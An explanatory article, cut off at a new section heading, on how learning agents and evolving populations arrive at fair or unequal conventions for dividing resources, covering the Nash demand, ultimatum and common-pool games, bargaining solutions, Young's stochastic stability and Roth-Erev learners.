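# How learning agents come to divide resources fairly or unfairly

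## What does it mean for learning agents to have a convention of fair division?

A division convention is a way of splitting a resource that agents follow because each does best by following it as long as the others do. Two fishing crews that share a bay might each take half the catch, fish on alternate days, or fall into a pattern in which one crew takes most of the fish. Each of these patterns is a convention if neither crew could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The lopsided pattern is then as stable as the others, even though it is unfair.

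Such patterns belong to both the study of learning and game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A learning agent is anything that changes its behaviour in response to payoffs. It may be a simple rule that repeats whatever has worked before or a large neural network, and it need not have a concept of fairness or a wish for it.

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis gave an early game-theoretic account of convention based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) uses a broader version that also covers taking turns, where the players follow a shared signal such as whose day it is. In his view, agents can learn the solution to a bargaining problem from repeated experience. The rival view, that ideally rational agents could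 work out the solution in advance, has a problem that appears in very small games.

### Three games

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a resource at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose there are 10 coins to divide. If the players demand 6 and 4, each gets its demand. If they demand 6 and 5, both get nothing. If they demand 3 and 4, each gets its demand, but 3 coins go to waste.

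In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy by the offer $p$ that an agent makes as proposer and its acceptance threshold $q$, the smallest offer it will accept as responder. With 10 coins, an offer of 3 to a responder whose threshold is 2 pays the proposer 7 and the responder 3. If the responder's threshold is 4, the same offer is rejected and both get nothing.

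In a common-pool game, several agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. Suppose two crews fish a bay that starts with 8 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold. Whatever they leave at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each crew takes 2 tonnes, 4 remain and the stock recovers fully, so they can do the same every year. If each takes 4, they catch more that season but leave no fish for the next. Catches of 3 and 1 preserve the stock just as well as 2 and 2, so a group can sustain the resource without dividing it fairly.

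In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of problem into a video game for learning agents. The agents walk around a map and collect apples. Apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, but if the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the game resets. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps, which they can use to keep rivals off a patch.

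### Too many equilibria

In the demand game, any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium. If one player demands 7 and the other 3, for example, the player demanding 7 would get nothing by asking for more, because the demands would then total more than 10, and would get less by asking for less. The same holds for the player demanding 3, and for both players in every other exact split, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all 10 coins. Both get nothing, but neither can get more by changing only its own demand.

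The ultimatum game also has many equilibria. Suppose the responder accepts only offers of at least 4 coins, and the proposer offers 4. The responder would refuse a lower offer, and a higher one would give away coins unnecessarily. The responder gains nothing by lowering its threshold and loses 4 coins by raising it. The same reasoning works for any other number, so we can't predict which split the players will reach just from knowing that both are rational and that each expects the other to be.

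Game theorists have tried to narrow the list of equilibria. The best-known method is subgame perfection, which keeps only those equilibria whose threats would be worth carrying out. A responder with a threshold of 4 is in effect threatening to refuse an offer of 1 coin, but if it received that offer, it would get 1 coin by accepting and nothing by refusing. Without such threats, the responder accepts any positive offer and the proposer offers at most 1 coin. People do not play this way. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent.

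The prediction also depends heavily on the rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a version in which a responder that refuses may make the next offer, but each refusal multiplies the pie's value by $\delta$. Let $\sigma$ be the proposer's share. A responder can expect $\delta\sigma$ from refusing, so the proposer must offer exactly that, which gives $\sigma = 1/(1+\delta)$. The proposer takes two thirds at $\delta = 0.5$ and 50.25 per cent at $\delta = 0.99$. The same solution concept therefore predicts near-total inequality without counter-offers, but a nearly even split when responders can make them and the players are patient.

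Repetition undoes most of the thinning. The relevant result is the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 for players who discount the future. Start from a player's minmax value, the payoff to which the others can hold it down however well it responds. Now take any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly achieve and that gives each of them more than this. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game delivers exactly those payoffs. (The players must be able to see each other's moves and share a source of randomness, and the set of eligible payoffs must not be degenerate.)

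Garrido-Merchán calculates how patient players must be to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever, steady cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting gives 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when $\gamma \geq 1/2$. Under tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so punishes more mildly, the threshold rises to $2/3$.

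The theorem also allows very unequal outcomes. In the same prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can also sustain average payoffs of 4.3 and 1.01 in equilibrium. The disadvantaged player accepts 1.01 because it would otherwise get 1. In a repeated ultimatum game, either side can hold the other to zero, the proposer by offering nothing and the responder by refusing everything, so patient players can sustain any division that leaves both with something. Reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of such a game therefore conveys very little unless the report also identifies which one. The equilibrium they reach depends on where they start, how they learn, and in some models on rare mistakes. Over a long time, these mistakes favour the conventions that theorists call stochastically stable.

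### Two standards for a fair bargain

Researchers in an older tradition study which split the players ought to reach. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented a bargain as the set of utility pairs available to two people, with zero for each if they don't agree. Utility is a numerical measure of how much someone values an outcome, and its unit is arbitrary. Nash then set conditions on the solution. No available alternative may be better for both people. If the situation is symmetric, both must gain equally. If the two would choose some point from a large set of options, they should still choose it when other options are removed.

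The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the point where the product of the two gains, $u_1 u_2$, is largest. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this point becomes $(1,1)$. No available point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because otherwise some point on the line between it and $(1,1)$ would have a product above 1. The set of available points therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has $(1,1)$ on its outer edge. Symmetry and efficiency require choosing $(1,1)$ from the square, and the condition about disappearing options means that $(1,1)$ must also be chosen from the original set. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also reaches a solution by a second route, through a model of the negotiation itself.

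The egalitarian solution instead makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, which usually means equal gains. When each player's utility is simply the money it receives, both rules give an even split. They give different splits when the players value the resource differently. Garrido-Merchán considers a pie of size 1 in which the first player's utility is its share $x$ and the second player's is $\sqrt{1-x}$, so each extra bit of pie adds less to the second player's utility than the last. The Nash solution maximises $x\sqrt{1-x}$ and gives the first player $2/3$. The egalitarian solution sets $x = \sqrt{1-x}$ and gives the first player 0.618.

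Which answer is fairer depends on whether one thinks the two players' utilities can be compared. Doubling the second player's utility numbers leaves its preferences unchanged and the Nash share at $2/3$, but raises the first player's egalitarian share to 0.828. Anyone who considers the unit of utility arbitrary will see this as a serious defect in the egalitarian answer. In Vanderschraaf's simulations, agents that learned inductively from experience could arrive at a variety of conventions. He argues that two of these can come to stand out, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, and that equal gains tend to prevail where the two differ. He, by contrast, takes this as support for including utility comparisons in the theory. The issue is a little easier for artificial agents because their rewards are explicit numbers, but whoever writes the reward function still chooses the scale.

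### How the agents learn

Replicator dynamics describe a population in which each member follows a fixed strategy and successful strategies spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the rule from a simple assumption about generations. If a fraction $p_i$ of the population uses strategy $i$, that strategy earns $W_i$ on average, and the whole population earns $\overline{W}$, then the next generation's fraction is

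$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{W_i}{\overline{W}}.$$

Subtracting $p_i$ from both sides and letting the steps become small gives the continuous form

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \frac{p_i\,(W_i - \overline{W})}{\overline{W}}.$$

Many authors drop the denominator, which in a single population changes the speed of the process but not its path. Suppose 60 per cent of a population demand 5 of 10 coins, 30 per cent demand 4 and 10 per cent demand 6, and they are paired at random. The demand for 5 succeeds nine times in ten and earns 4.5 on average. The demand for 4 always succeeds and earns 4. The demand for 6 succeeds only against 4 and earns 1.8 on average. The population average is 4.08, so in the next generation the share demanding 5 grows to about 66 per cent and the share demanding 6 shrinks to about 4 per cent.

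Roth-Erev learning, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, takes place inside a single agent. Each action $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the agent picks actions in proportion to weight. After a round in which it chose action $j$ and earned payoff $u$,

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + u, \qquad \Pr(j) = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose an agent has a weight of 10 on each of two demands. If it earns 6 coins from one of them, it will choose that demand next time with probability 16/26, or about 62 per cent. If the weights had already grown to 500 each, the same 6 coins would raise the probability only to 50.3 per cent. Early luck therefore affects an agent's choices much more than later experience, and the agent can form a habit before it has tried anything better.

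Q-learning adds a view of the future. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is whatever the agent perceives, for instance what both players did last round. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. After receiving payoff $\Pi$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates the estimate, in the form that Zheng and colleagues give, by

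$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\Pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how strongly new experience overwrites the old estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts. If the old estimate is 2, the payoff is 5, the best estimate in the next state is 10, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the new estimate is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (5 + 9) = 3.2$. The choice of state matters as much as either parameter, because an agent whose state leaves out its partner's last move cannot reward or punish that move.

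When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the Q-values, which is how the agents of Perolat and colleagues learn to pick apples. In policy-gradient methods, the network instead takes the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each action, without ranking actions by estimated value. After a stretch of play, training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by higher returns become more probable and actions followed by lower returns become less probable. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. One part of the system chooses actions and another estimates the return to expect from the current situation, so returns count as high or low relative to that estimate.

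The single-agent learning rules all face the same problem when several agents use them at once, because the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume an environment that works in a fixed way. Treating the other players as part of the environment is legitimate while their behavior stays fixed, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, but not while they are also learning. There is in general no proof that such agents will settle into stable behavior, let alone a fair split, so researchers mostly have to run simulations to find out.

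### Copying others or learning from one's own payoffs

In the usual social interpretation of the replicator equation, people see who is doing well and copy them. Zheng and colleagues call this imitation learning and contrast it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses only its own experience. Imitation requires information that agents often lack, since people can usually see what their neighbours do but not what they earn. The evidence on humans is mixed. In one experiment that the review cites, imitation could explain about 62 per cent of strategic choices, but not the rest.

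Whether agents imitate others or learn from their own payoffs can affect how they divide resources. If one agent demands 6 coins among neighbours that demand 4, it earns more than they do, so imitators copy it, and then two demands of 6 meet and both fail. A neighbour that learns only from its own payoffs doesn't see the 6 coins, so it raises its demand only if it happens to try a higher one and earns more. Imitation also spreads strategies between agents, whereas two agents that learn only from their own payoffs can specialise, one in demanding a lot and the other in demanding little.

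Evolution and individual learning are still closely related mathematically. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a simple form of learning from one's own payoffs follows the replicator equation when the learning steps are very small. The fractions $p_i$ are then one agent's probabilities of choosing each action, rather than shares of a population. A version of Q-learning with constant random exploration follows the same equation plus a term that, like mutation, pushes every action back towards equal probability. Evolutionary results are therefore a reasonable first guess about learning agents, but only a first guess, because the Börgers-Sarin result holds over a fixed stretch of time, while a convention depends on where agents end up in the long run.

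### Measuring fairness

For two agents, the simplest measure of unfairness is the difference between their payoffs. For larger groups most researchers use the Gini coefficient, the standard statistic of income inequality. Perolat and colleagues define equality among $N$ agents with total rewards $R^1, \dots, R^N$ as one minus the Gini coefficient:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}.$$

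A score of 1 means that all the agents received the same amount. The lowest possible score is $1/N$, when one agent takes everything, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. A score of 0.6 therefore describes severe inequality between two agents but milder inequality among twelve. The score also depends on the period measured. Two agents that take turns winning a prize look completely unequal in any single round but perfectly equal over an even number of rounds.

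Neither measure registers how much there was to share. The table applies both to two agents who had 10 coins to divide.

| Payoffs | Fraction of the 10 coins used | Difference | Equality $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.0 | 0 | undefined |

Two agents that both get nothing are perfectly equal, but their Gini coefficient is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, so agents that all have nothing count as perfectly equal. The paper also reports average resources and the level of cooperation, so a reader can distinguish this outcome from one where agents have equal shares of something.

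Neither equality nor efficiency is a good guide on its own. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compared several ways of handing out a common resource, among them equal allocation and a mechanism that a reinforcement learning agent had discovered. The learned mechanism produced the largest surplus, but equal allocation had a significantly lower Gini coefficient, because the coefficient is lowest after a collapse, when nobody gets anything. Ranking the two by equality alone would therefore favour equal allocation, even though it left people poorer. Ranking by efficiency alone would fail to distinguish a split of 9 and 1 from a split of 5 and 5, because the totals are the same.

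Common-pool games need at least one more measure, of how long the resource lasts. Perolat and colleagues record the average time at which agents collect their rewards, and a measure of peace that falls when agents remove one another from play. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which language-model agents manage a shared resource, measures how long the stock stays above a minimum level and compares the harvest with the maximum possible. In the bay with 8 tonnes of fish, two crews that take 4 tonnes each in the first season have a perfect equality score, but they empty the bay. After ten seasons they have 8 tonnes between them, while two crews that take only 2 tonnes each per season have 40 tonnes between them.

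## Why does the equal split so often win when both sides name their shares at once?

Every exact split is an equilibrium of the Nash demand game, but people who play it in the laboratory keep choosing the equal one. Alexander and Skyrms point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999) that rational-choice theory can't explain why. Evolutionary models offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to value fairness. The modeller starts with a population of agents who make different demands, lets the more successful demands spread, and sees which ones survive.

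### Modest, fair and greedy demands

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Evolution of the Social Contract*, a 1996 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, later worked out the mathematics. Members of a very large population meet in random pairs to divide a cake. Each of them always makes the same demand, which is 1/3 of the cake (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). If $m$, $f$ and $g$ are the fractions of the population making these demands, their average payoffs are

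$$U_m = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad U_f = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g), \qquad U_g = \tfrac{2}{3}\,m.$$

A modest demand is met whatever the other side asks for. A fair demand fails only if the other side is greedy, while a greedy demand succeeds only if the other side is modest. Under the replicator dynamics, a demand spreads when it earns more than the population average.

If everyone is fair, everyone earns 1/2. A modest newcomer would earn 1/3 and a greedy newcomer nothing, so neither can spread. No other single demand has this property. Greedy newcomers can spread among modest agents because they earn more, and modest newcomers can spread among greedy agents, who get nothing from one another.

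However, a population can also settle into a stable mixture of demands. Suppose half the agents are modest and half are greedy. The modest agents earn 1/3. The greedy agents get 2/3 in half of their meetings and nothing in the rest, so they also average 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, which averages 1/4, so it dies out. If the number of greedy agents rises, they meet each other more often, earn less than 1/3 and shrink back to half. This population is unequal and also wasteful, averaging 1/3 where a fair population earns 1/2, because greedy pairs get nothing and modest pairs leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

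A population's starting mix of demands determines which of the two outcomes it reaches. Fair agents earn more than modest ones only while greedy agents make up less than a third of the population. The dividing line between the two outcomes passes through a point with 1/2 modest, 1/3 greedy and 1/6 fair agents, where all three demands earn 1/3 and the slightest disturbance moves the population towards one outcome or the other. If more than 70 per cent are fair, the fair demand is certain to take over, since it earns at least 0.35 while a modest demand earns 0.33 and a greedy one at most 0.2. Skyrms shows that this result holds under any dynamics in which the highest-earning demand always grows, not just the replicator equation.

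To find out how often each outcome occurs, Alexander and Skyrms simulated a finer version of the game, in which two players divide ten dimes. They started 100,000 populations from random mixtures of demands and ran the replicator dynamics until each population settled.

| Final population | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
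| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |
| Some demand 0, the rest 10 | 0 |

With other coin sizes, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to the equal split. The more extreme a mixture was, the less often it appeared. This is some help in explaining fairness, but not a lot. More than a third of the populations ended up unfair, and the percentages assume that every starting mixture is equally likely, which nobody has a way of checking. (The modeller also hands the agents a ready-made list of demands, where real agents might have to invent their own.)

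### When like meets like

Skyrms got a much stronger result by dropping the assumption of random meetings. Let $e$ measure how much more often than chance agents meet their own kind. If a fraction $x_i$ of the population makes demand $i$, an agent making that demand meets another such agent with probability

$$x_i + e\,(1 - x_i).$$

At $e = 0$ agents meet at random, and at $e = 1$ they meet only agents who make the same demand. Meeting their own kind more often favours agents who make the fair demand, because that demand earns more against itself than any other demand earns against itself.

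Fair agents can break up the mixture of modest and greedy agents if $e$ is large enough. The mixture is in balance when greedy agents earn 1/3, so they must meet modest agents half the time. A rare fair newcomer also meets modest agents half the time, and it meets other fair agents with probability $e$. It therefore earns $1/4 + e/2$, which is more than 1/3 once $e$ exceeds 1/6. Skyrms uses $e = 0.2$, where the newcomer earns 0.35, and shows that every population containing any fair agents then becomes entirely fair.

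D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms had given all the agents the same tendency to meet their own kind, although only the fair ones benefit from it. Modest agents earn 1/3 whoever they meet. Greedy agents get nothing from one another and would do best to keep apart. They also doubted that sensible agents would form clusters by copying their neighbors, since the best response to modest neighbors is to be greedy.

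They ran simulations in which each type pursued its own interest. When only the fair agents sought each other out, again with $e = 0.2$, the stable mixture of greedy and modest agents returned. Because these two types now balance at half each, a fair newcomer meets a fair agent with probability 0.2 and a modest one with probability 0.4. It therefore earns 0.3, slightly too little for fair agents to spread. When greedy agents also avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points leading to the mixture grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by roughly another 13 per cent when being choosy reduced an agent's payoff, a loss that modest agents avoid because they have no reason to choose.

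In his reply, Skyrms examined whether the models were structurally stable, meaning that small changes to the equations would not alter the overall picture. The model with $e = 0.2$ is structurally stable, and its result also holds if the replicator equation is replaced by any other rule under which a demand becomes more common exactly when it earns more than the average. The random-meeting model is not structurally stable, because when everyone is greedy, a fair newcomer earns nothing, just like everyone else. A tiny change in the payoffs can then decide whether fair agents start to spread.

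But structural stability concerns small changes, and D'Arms and colleagues had made large ones. Skyrms accepts that arbitrary changes in who meets whom can change the outcome. He suspected that the mixture would become unstable again if fair agents sought each other out, and greedy agents avoided each other, more strongly than in the critics' main simulations. But the critics had found that strengthening both tendencies only increased the share of starting points that led to the mixture, and Skyrms left the question open. The critics seem to be right on the main point. A tendency for like to meet like explains little if the modeller simply assumes it, and Skyrms himself says that completing the explanation would take independent arguments for it.

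### Bargaining with neighbours

In Alexander and Skyrms's own model, agents come to play mostly against others who make the same demand, without anyone arranging it. The model places 10,000 agents on a square grid, each with eight neighbours. In every generation, each agent plays the ten-dime game with all its neighbours and adds up its winnings. It then copies the demand of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour won more. Successful demands therefore spread from neighbour to neighbour, forming patches of agents who make the same demand.

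The equal split took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs. This took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. In all the exceptions, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had started out demanding half.

The explanation lies at the edge of a patch. Take a straight border between agents who demand 5 and a mixture of agents who demand 4 and 6:

- A fair agent one row behind the border has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes.
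- An agent on the border who demands 6 gets nothing from its three fair neighbours. Even if its other five neighbours all demand 4, it earns only 30.
- The fair agents facing it earn 35, so it copies them, and the border moves forward.

An agent that demands 9 can do better for a while. If five of its neighbours demand 1, it earns 45, more than anyone nearby, and all its neighbours copy it. They then get nothing from each other, and in the next generation the fair agents regain the places they lost.

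Alexander and Skyrms also checked that the equal split won because of the neighbourhoods, not because agents copied their most successful neighbour. When they made agents only more likely to copy more successful neighbours, the equal split won 9,973 of 10,000 runs, against 9,972 under the original rule. When they instead gave each agent new random "neighbours" every generation, the equal split won only about 6,800 to 7,000 runs, close to the replicator result.

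This partly answers D'Arms and colleagues, but the grid rules out the behaviour that worried them, because greedy agents can't move away from one another. The agents also need to know what their neighbours earn, and agents that learn only from their own payoffs don't have that information. Nor can agents on the grid tell one kind of agent from another. O'Connor (2022) argues in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that fairness is no longer the expected outcome once a population contains visible groups.

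### Learning from a sample of the past

The economist Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) models agents who respond to what they have seen the other side do and occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes can eventually dislodge any convention, so which one prevails in the long run depends on how many mistakes it takes to dislodge each.

Suppose landlords and tenants repeatedly divide a crop. Before making a demand, each agent looks at a random sample of recent demands from the other side and chooses the demand that would do best against them. Occasionally it errs and demands something else. If landlords have been taking a share $x$ and tenants $1-x$, each side's best response is to keep making the same demand, so without errors this convention would last forever.

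Now let demands come in steps of 0.1, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of the tenants in a landlord's sample mistakenly asked for one step too much. If the landlord keeps demanding $x$, it expects to clash with such tenants and earn $x(1-p)$. If it gives up one step, its demand fits with everyone's and it earns $x - 0.1$ for certain. Giving way is at least as good when

$$x - 0.1 \;\geq\; x(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \;\geq\; \frac{0.1}{x}.$$

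Mistakes in the other direction have less effect on an even split. If some tenants ask for too little, the landlord could ask for more, but it would then get nothing from the tenants who still ask for half. Asking for more would be worthwhile only if such mistakes made up at least half of its sample.

At 50:50, then, either side gives way when 20 per cent of its sample consists of mistaken demands. At 70:30, the side with 30 per cent gives way at 33 per cent, but the side with 70 per cent gives way at only 14. The richer side gives way more easily because one step is a small part of what it has, while refusing to concede risks losing everything. Mistakes can therefore move a population towards the middle more easily than away from it. Moving from 70:30 to 60:40 takes 14 per cent mistaken demands, and moving from 60:40 to 50:50 takes 17, but leaving 50:50 takes 20.

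These small differences matter a great deal when mistakes are rare. With a sample of 100 records, a landlord or tenant must see 20 mistakes to leave 50:50, and the richer side must see 17 to leave 60:40. If each demand is mistaken with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing $k$ mistakes at once is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^k$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, 20 mistakes become far less likely than 17, and the share of time the population spends at 50:50 approaches 100 per cent, which makes the equal split stochastically stable.

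The drawback is that this can take a very long time. Alexander and Skyrms consider a single population of 10,000 playing the ten-dime game, stuck in the mixture in which about 3,333 agents demand 6 and the rest demand 4. Demanding 5 earns more than demanding 4 only if fewer than a fifth of the population demand 6, so 1,334 of the agents demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment for the population to escape. They call this an explanation that "lives at infinity".

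Smaller samples would let mistakes overturn conventions sooner in Young's model, but they can also remove the equal split's advantage. An agent that looks at only ten records may abandon either 70:30 or 50:50 after seeing two mistakes (at 50:50, two mistakes make it indifferent). The prediction is most convincing when samples are large enough that the equal split takes more mistakes to overturn than other splits, but small enough that mistakes can overturn conventions within a reasonable time.

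### Parties who are not alike

A larger sample also gives a side more bargaining power. Suppose landlords look at 60 records and tenants at 40. At 50:50, a landlord must see 12 mistakes before it gives way, but a tenant only 8, so tenants give way more easily. At 60:40 in the landlords' favour, both sides must see 10, which makes this the hardest split to leave. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) summarise the general result in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*: the population settles on the Nash bargaining solution, with each side's bargaining power given by its sample size. When the two populations are alike in every respect, that solution is an equal split.

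We can see where the Nash solution comes from by repeating the calculation for agents who value the resource differently. Let a landlord's utility from its share be $u(x)$ and a tenant's be $v(y)$, where $y = 1 - x$, and let demands come in small steps of size $\delta$. The landlord gives up a step when the fraction of mistakes in its sample reaches about $\delta\,u'(x)/u(x)$, and the tenant when it reaches about $\delta\,v'(y)/v(y)$. If both sides look at equally large samples, the hardest split to leave is the one where the two fractions are equal:

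$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = \frac{v'(y)}{v(y)}.$$

This condition also maximizes the product $u(x)\,v(y)$. If tenants have the square-root utility of the second player in Garrido-Merchán's example, the landlords end up with the same two thirds. So the process that leads similar parties to an equal split can also produce an unequal split when the parties differ. Vanderschraaf's inductive learners tended towards equal gains instead, so learning alone doesn't guarantee the Nash solution.

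*Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds agents who predict how the other side will respond to past play and then respond to that prediction. This gives them an advantage in some cases, but bargaining still leads to the Nash solution, as in Young's model, if everyone is equally well informed about the past.

The equal split is less stable when some agents can see what their opponent is committed to demanding. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated a population of 100 in which some agents always make the same demand, while "responsive" agents recognise such an opponent and ask for whatever is left. Two responsive agents split the resource equally. Without responsive agents, the population quickly settled on equal demands and stayed close to them. With responsive agents and a 1 per cent rate of random changes, it repeatedly went through periods of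 unequal demands and failed bargains.

When committed fair agents meet responsive ones, everyone gets half, so responsive agents can become more numerous by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, an agent that demands everything earns more than 1/2 on average, because every responsive agent gives in to it. Greedy demands can then spread. The equal split is therefore safe in this model only while most agents refuse to take less than half.

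### The kind of mistake matters

Young's agents are equally likely to make any mistake, including one that would leave them worse off if everyone adopted it. In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) find this implausible in economic conflicts. Employers lock out workers whose demands they consider too high, for example, but they don't accidentally experiment with paying more. In the paper's model, agents depart from a convention only by trying for one that would suit them better.

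This doesn't change which outcome is selected in the demand game, because the mistakes that matter there are already those of agents who ask for too much. It does make a difference in the contract game, where both sides get nothing unless they name exactly the same division, even if their demands add up to no more than the whole. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, which pay the row and column players 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1, respectively.

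If mistakes are accidental, the contract that pays 12 and 20 wins because it takes the most mistakes to leave. A side moves to a contract it prefers once enough of the other side offer it by accident. Under the 5-and-60 contract, row players switch once 12 per cent of column players mistakenly offer them 36, because $0.12 \times 36$ is about as much as $0.88 \times 5$. Leaving the 36-and-1 contract takes mistakes by less than 2 per cent of one side, but leaving the 12-and-20 contract takes mistakes by 25 per cent. The 12-and-20 contract is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which pays the two sides in proportion to the most that each could get, since 12 to 20 is the same ratio as 36 to 60.

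If agents only try for contracts they prefer, they have to force the other side to accept something worse. Column players can move the population from a contract that pays row players 36 and column players 1 to one that pays 12 and 20 if 75 per cent of them insist on it, and from there to 5 and 60 if 71 per cent do. To reverse these moves, 75 per cent and then 95 per cent of row players would have to insist. The population therefore spends most of its time at 5 and 60, which is the Nash solution because $5 \times 60$ is the largest of the three products. Changing only the direction of the mistakes has replaced the fairly balanced contract of 12 and 20 with one that pays one side twelve times as much as the other.

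Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, added a second distinction. Under the logit rule, an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose by it. Combining the two distinctions gives four different answers for the contract game when the populations are large and of equal size.

| | Mistakes in any direction | Only mistakes that ask for more |
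|---|---|---|
| All such mistakes equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Costly mistakes less likely | A new "Logit" solution | Egalitarian |

The egalitarian result arises because the side that earns least under a convention also loses least by departing from it, so that side is the most likely to try something else. The most durable convention is therefore the one that gives the worse-off side as much as possible. The Logit solution maximises a version of the Nash product adjusted for each side's best possible payoff.

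When two sides value money in the same way and are otherwise alike, all four solutions give an equal split. The choice between them matters only when the parties have different payoffs available, and it matters less in the demand game. According to results reviewed by Hwang and colleagues, three of the four kinds of mistake lead to the Nash solution in that game. The fourth, in which a side asks for more and is less likely to make mistakes that would lose it more, leads to a more equal split.

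Hwang and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments on the contract game to test what kinds of mistake people make. Of the players' departures from the best response, 83 per cent could have been bids for more, and costly departures were less common. The players did not know their opponents' payoffs, so they couldn't have been applying a norm about dividing the surplus. These findings point towards the egalitarian solution, but the sessions were too short to show where a population would settle in the long run, so that part of the argument still rests on the theory.

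A side can gain an advantage from being smaller, even with the same payoffs and the same kind of mistake. In the model of Naidu and colleagues, agents respond to the whole population on the other side. Suppose 100 landlords and 200 tenants play the demand game and currently split the crop equally. The tenants give way if 20 landlords ask for more, but the landlords give way only if 40 tenants do. The two thresholds are equal, at 30 each, only when the landlords get two thirds of the crop.

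## What happens when agents must discover their own demands by trial and error?

Most of the models so far give agents a ready-made list of demands and some information about what others ask for or earn. Real bargainers may have neither. *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games* (Freeborn, 2023) studies two agents who start with no demands and see only their own payoffs. They play the Nash demand game against each other thousands of times. Each learns by the Roth-Erev rule, which adds whatever a demand earns to that demand's weight.

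Each agent starts with no demands, only an option to invent one, which has a permanent weight of 1. An agent that picks this option draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to its list of demands with a weight of 1, and immediately demands that share of the resource.

In the first round, both players have to invent a demand. Suppose player A draws 0.7 and player B draws 0.2. The demands add up to 0.9, so both succeed, and their weights rise to 1.7 and 1.2. A will repeat its demand with probability 1.7/2.7, or 63 per cent, and otherwise invent a new one. B will repeat its demand with probability 1.2/2.2, or 55 per cent.

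Suppose that in the second round A repeats 0.7 and B invents 0.5. The demands add up to 1.2, so both get nothing and no weight rises. B keeps 0.5 on its list with a weight of 1, but is more likely to go back to 0.2 (37.5 per cent) than to try 0.5 again (31 per cent).

### How early luck becomes a trap

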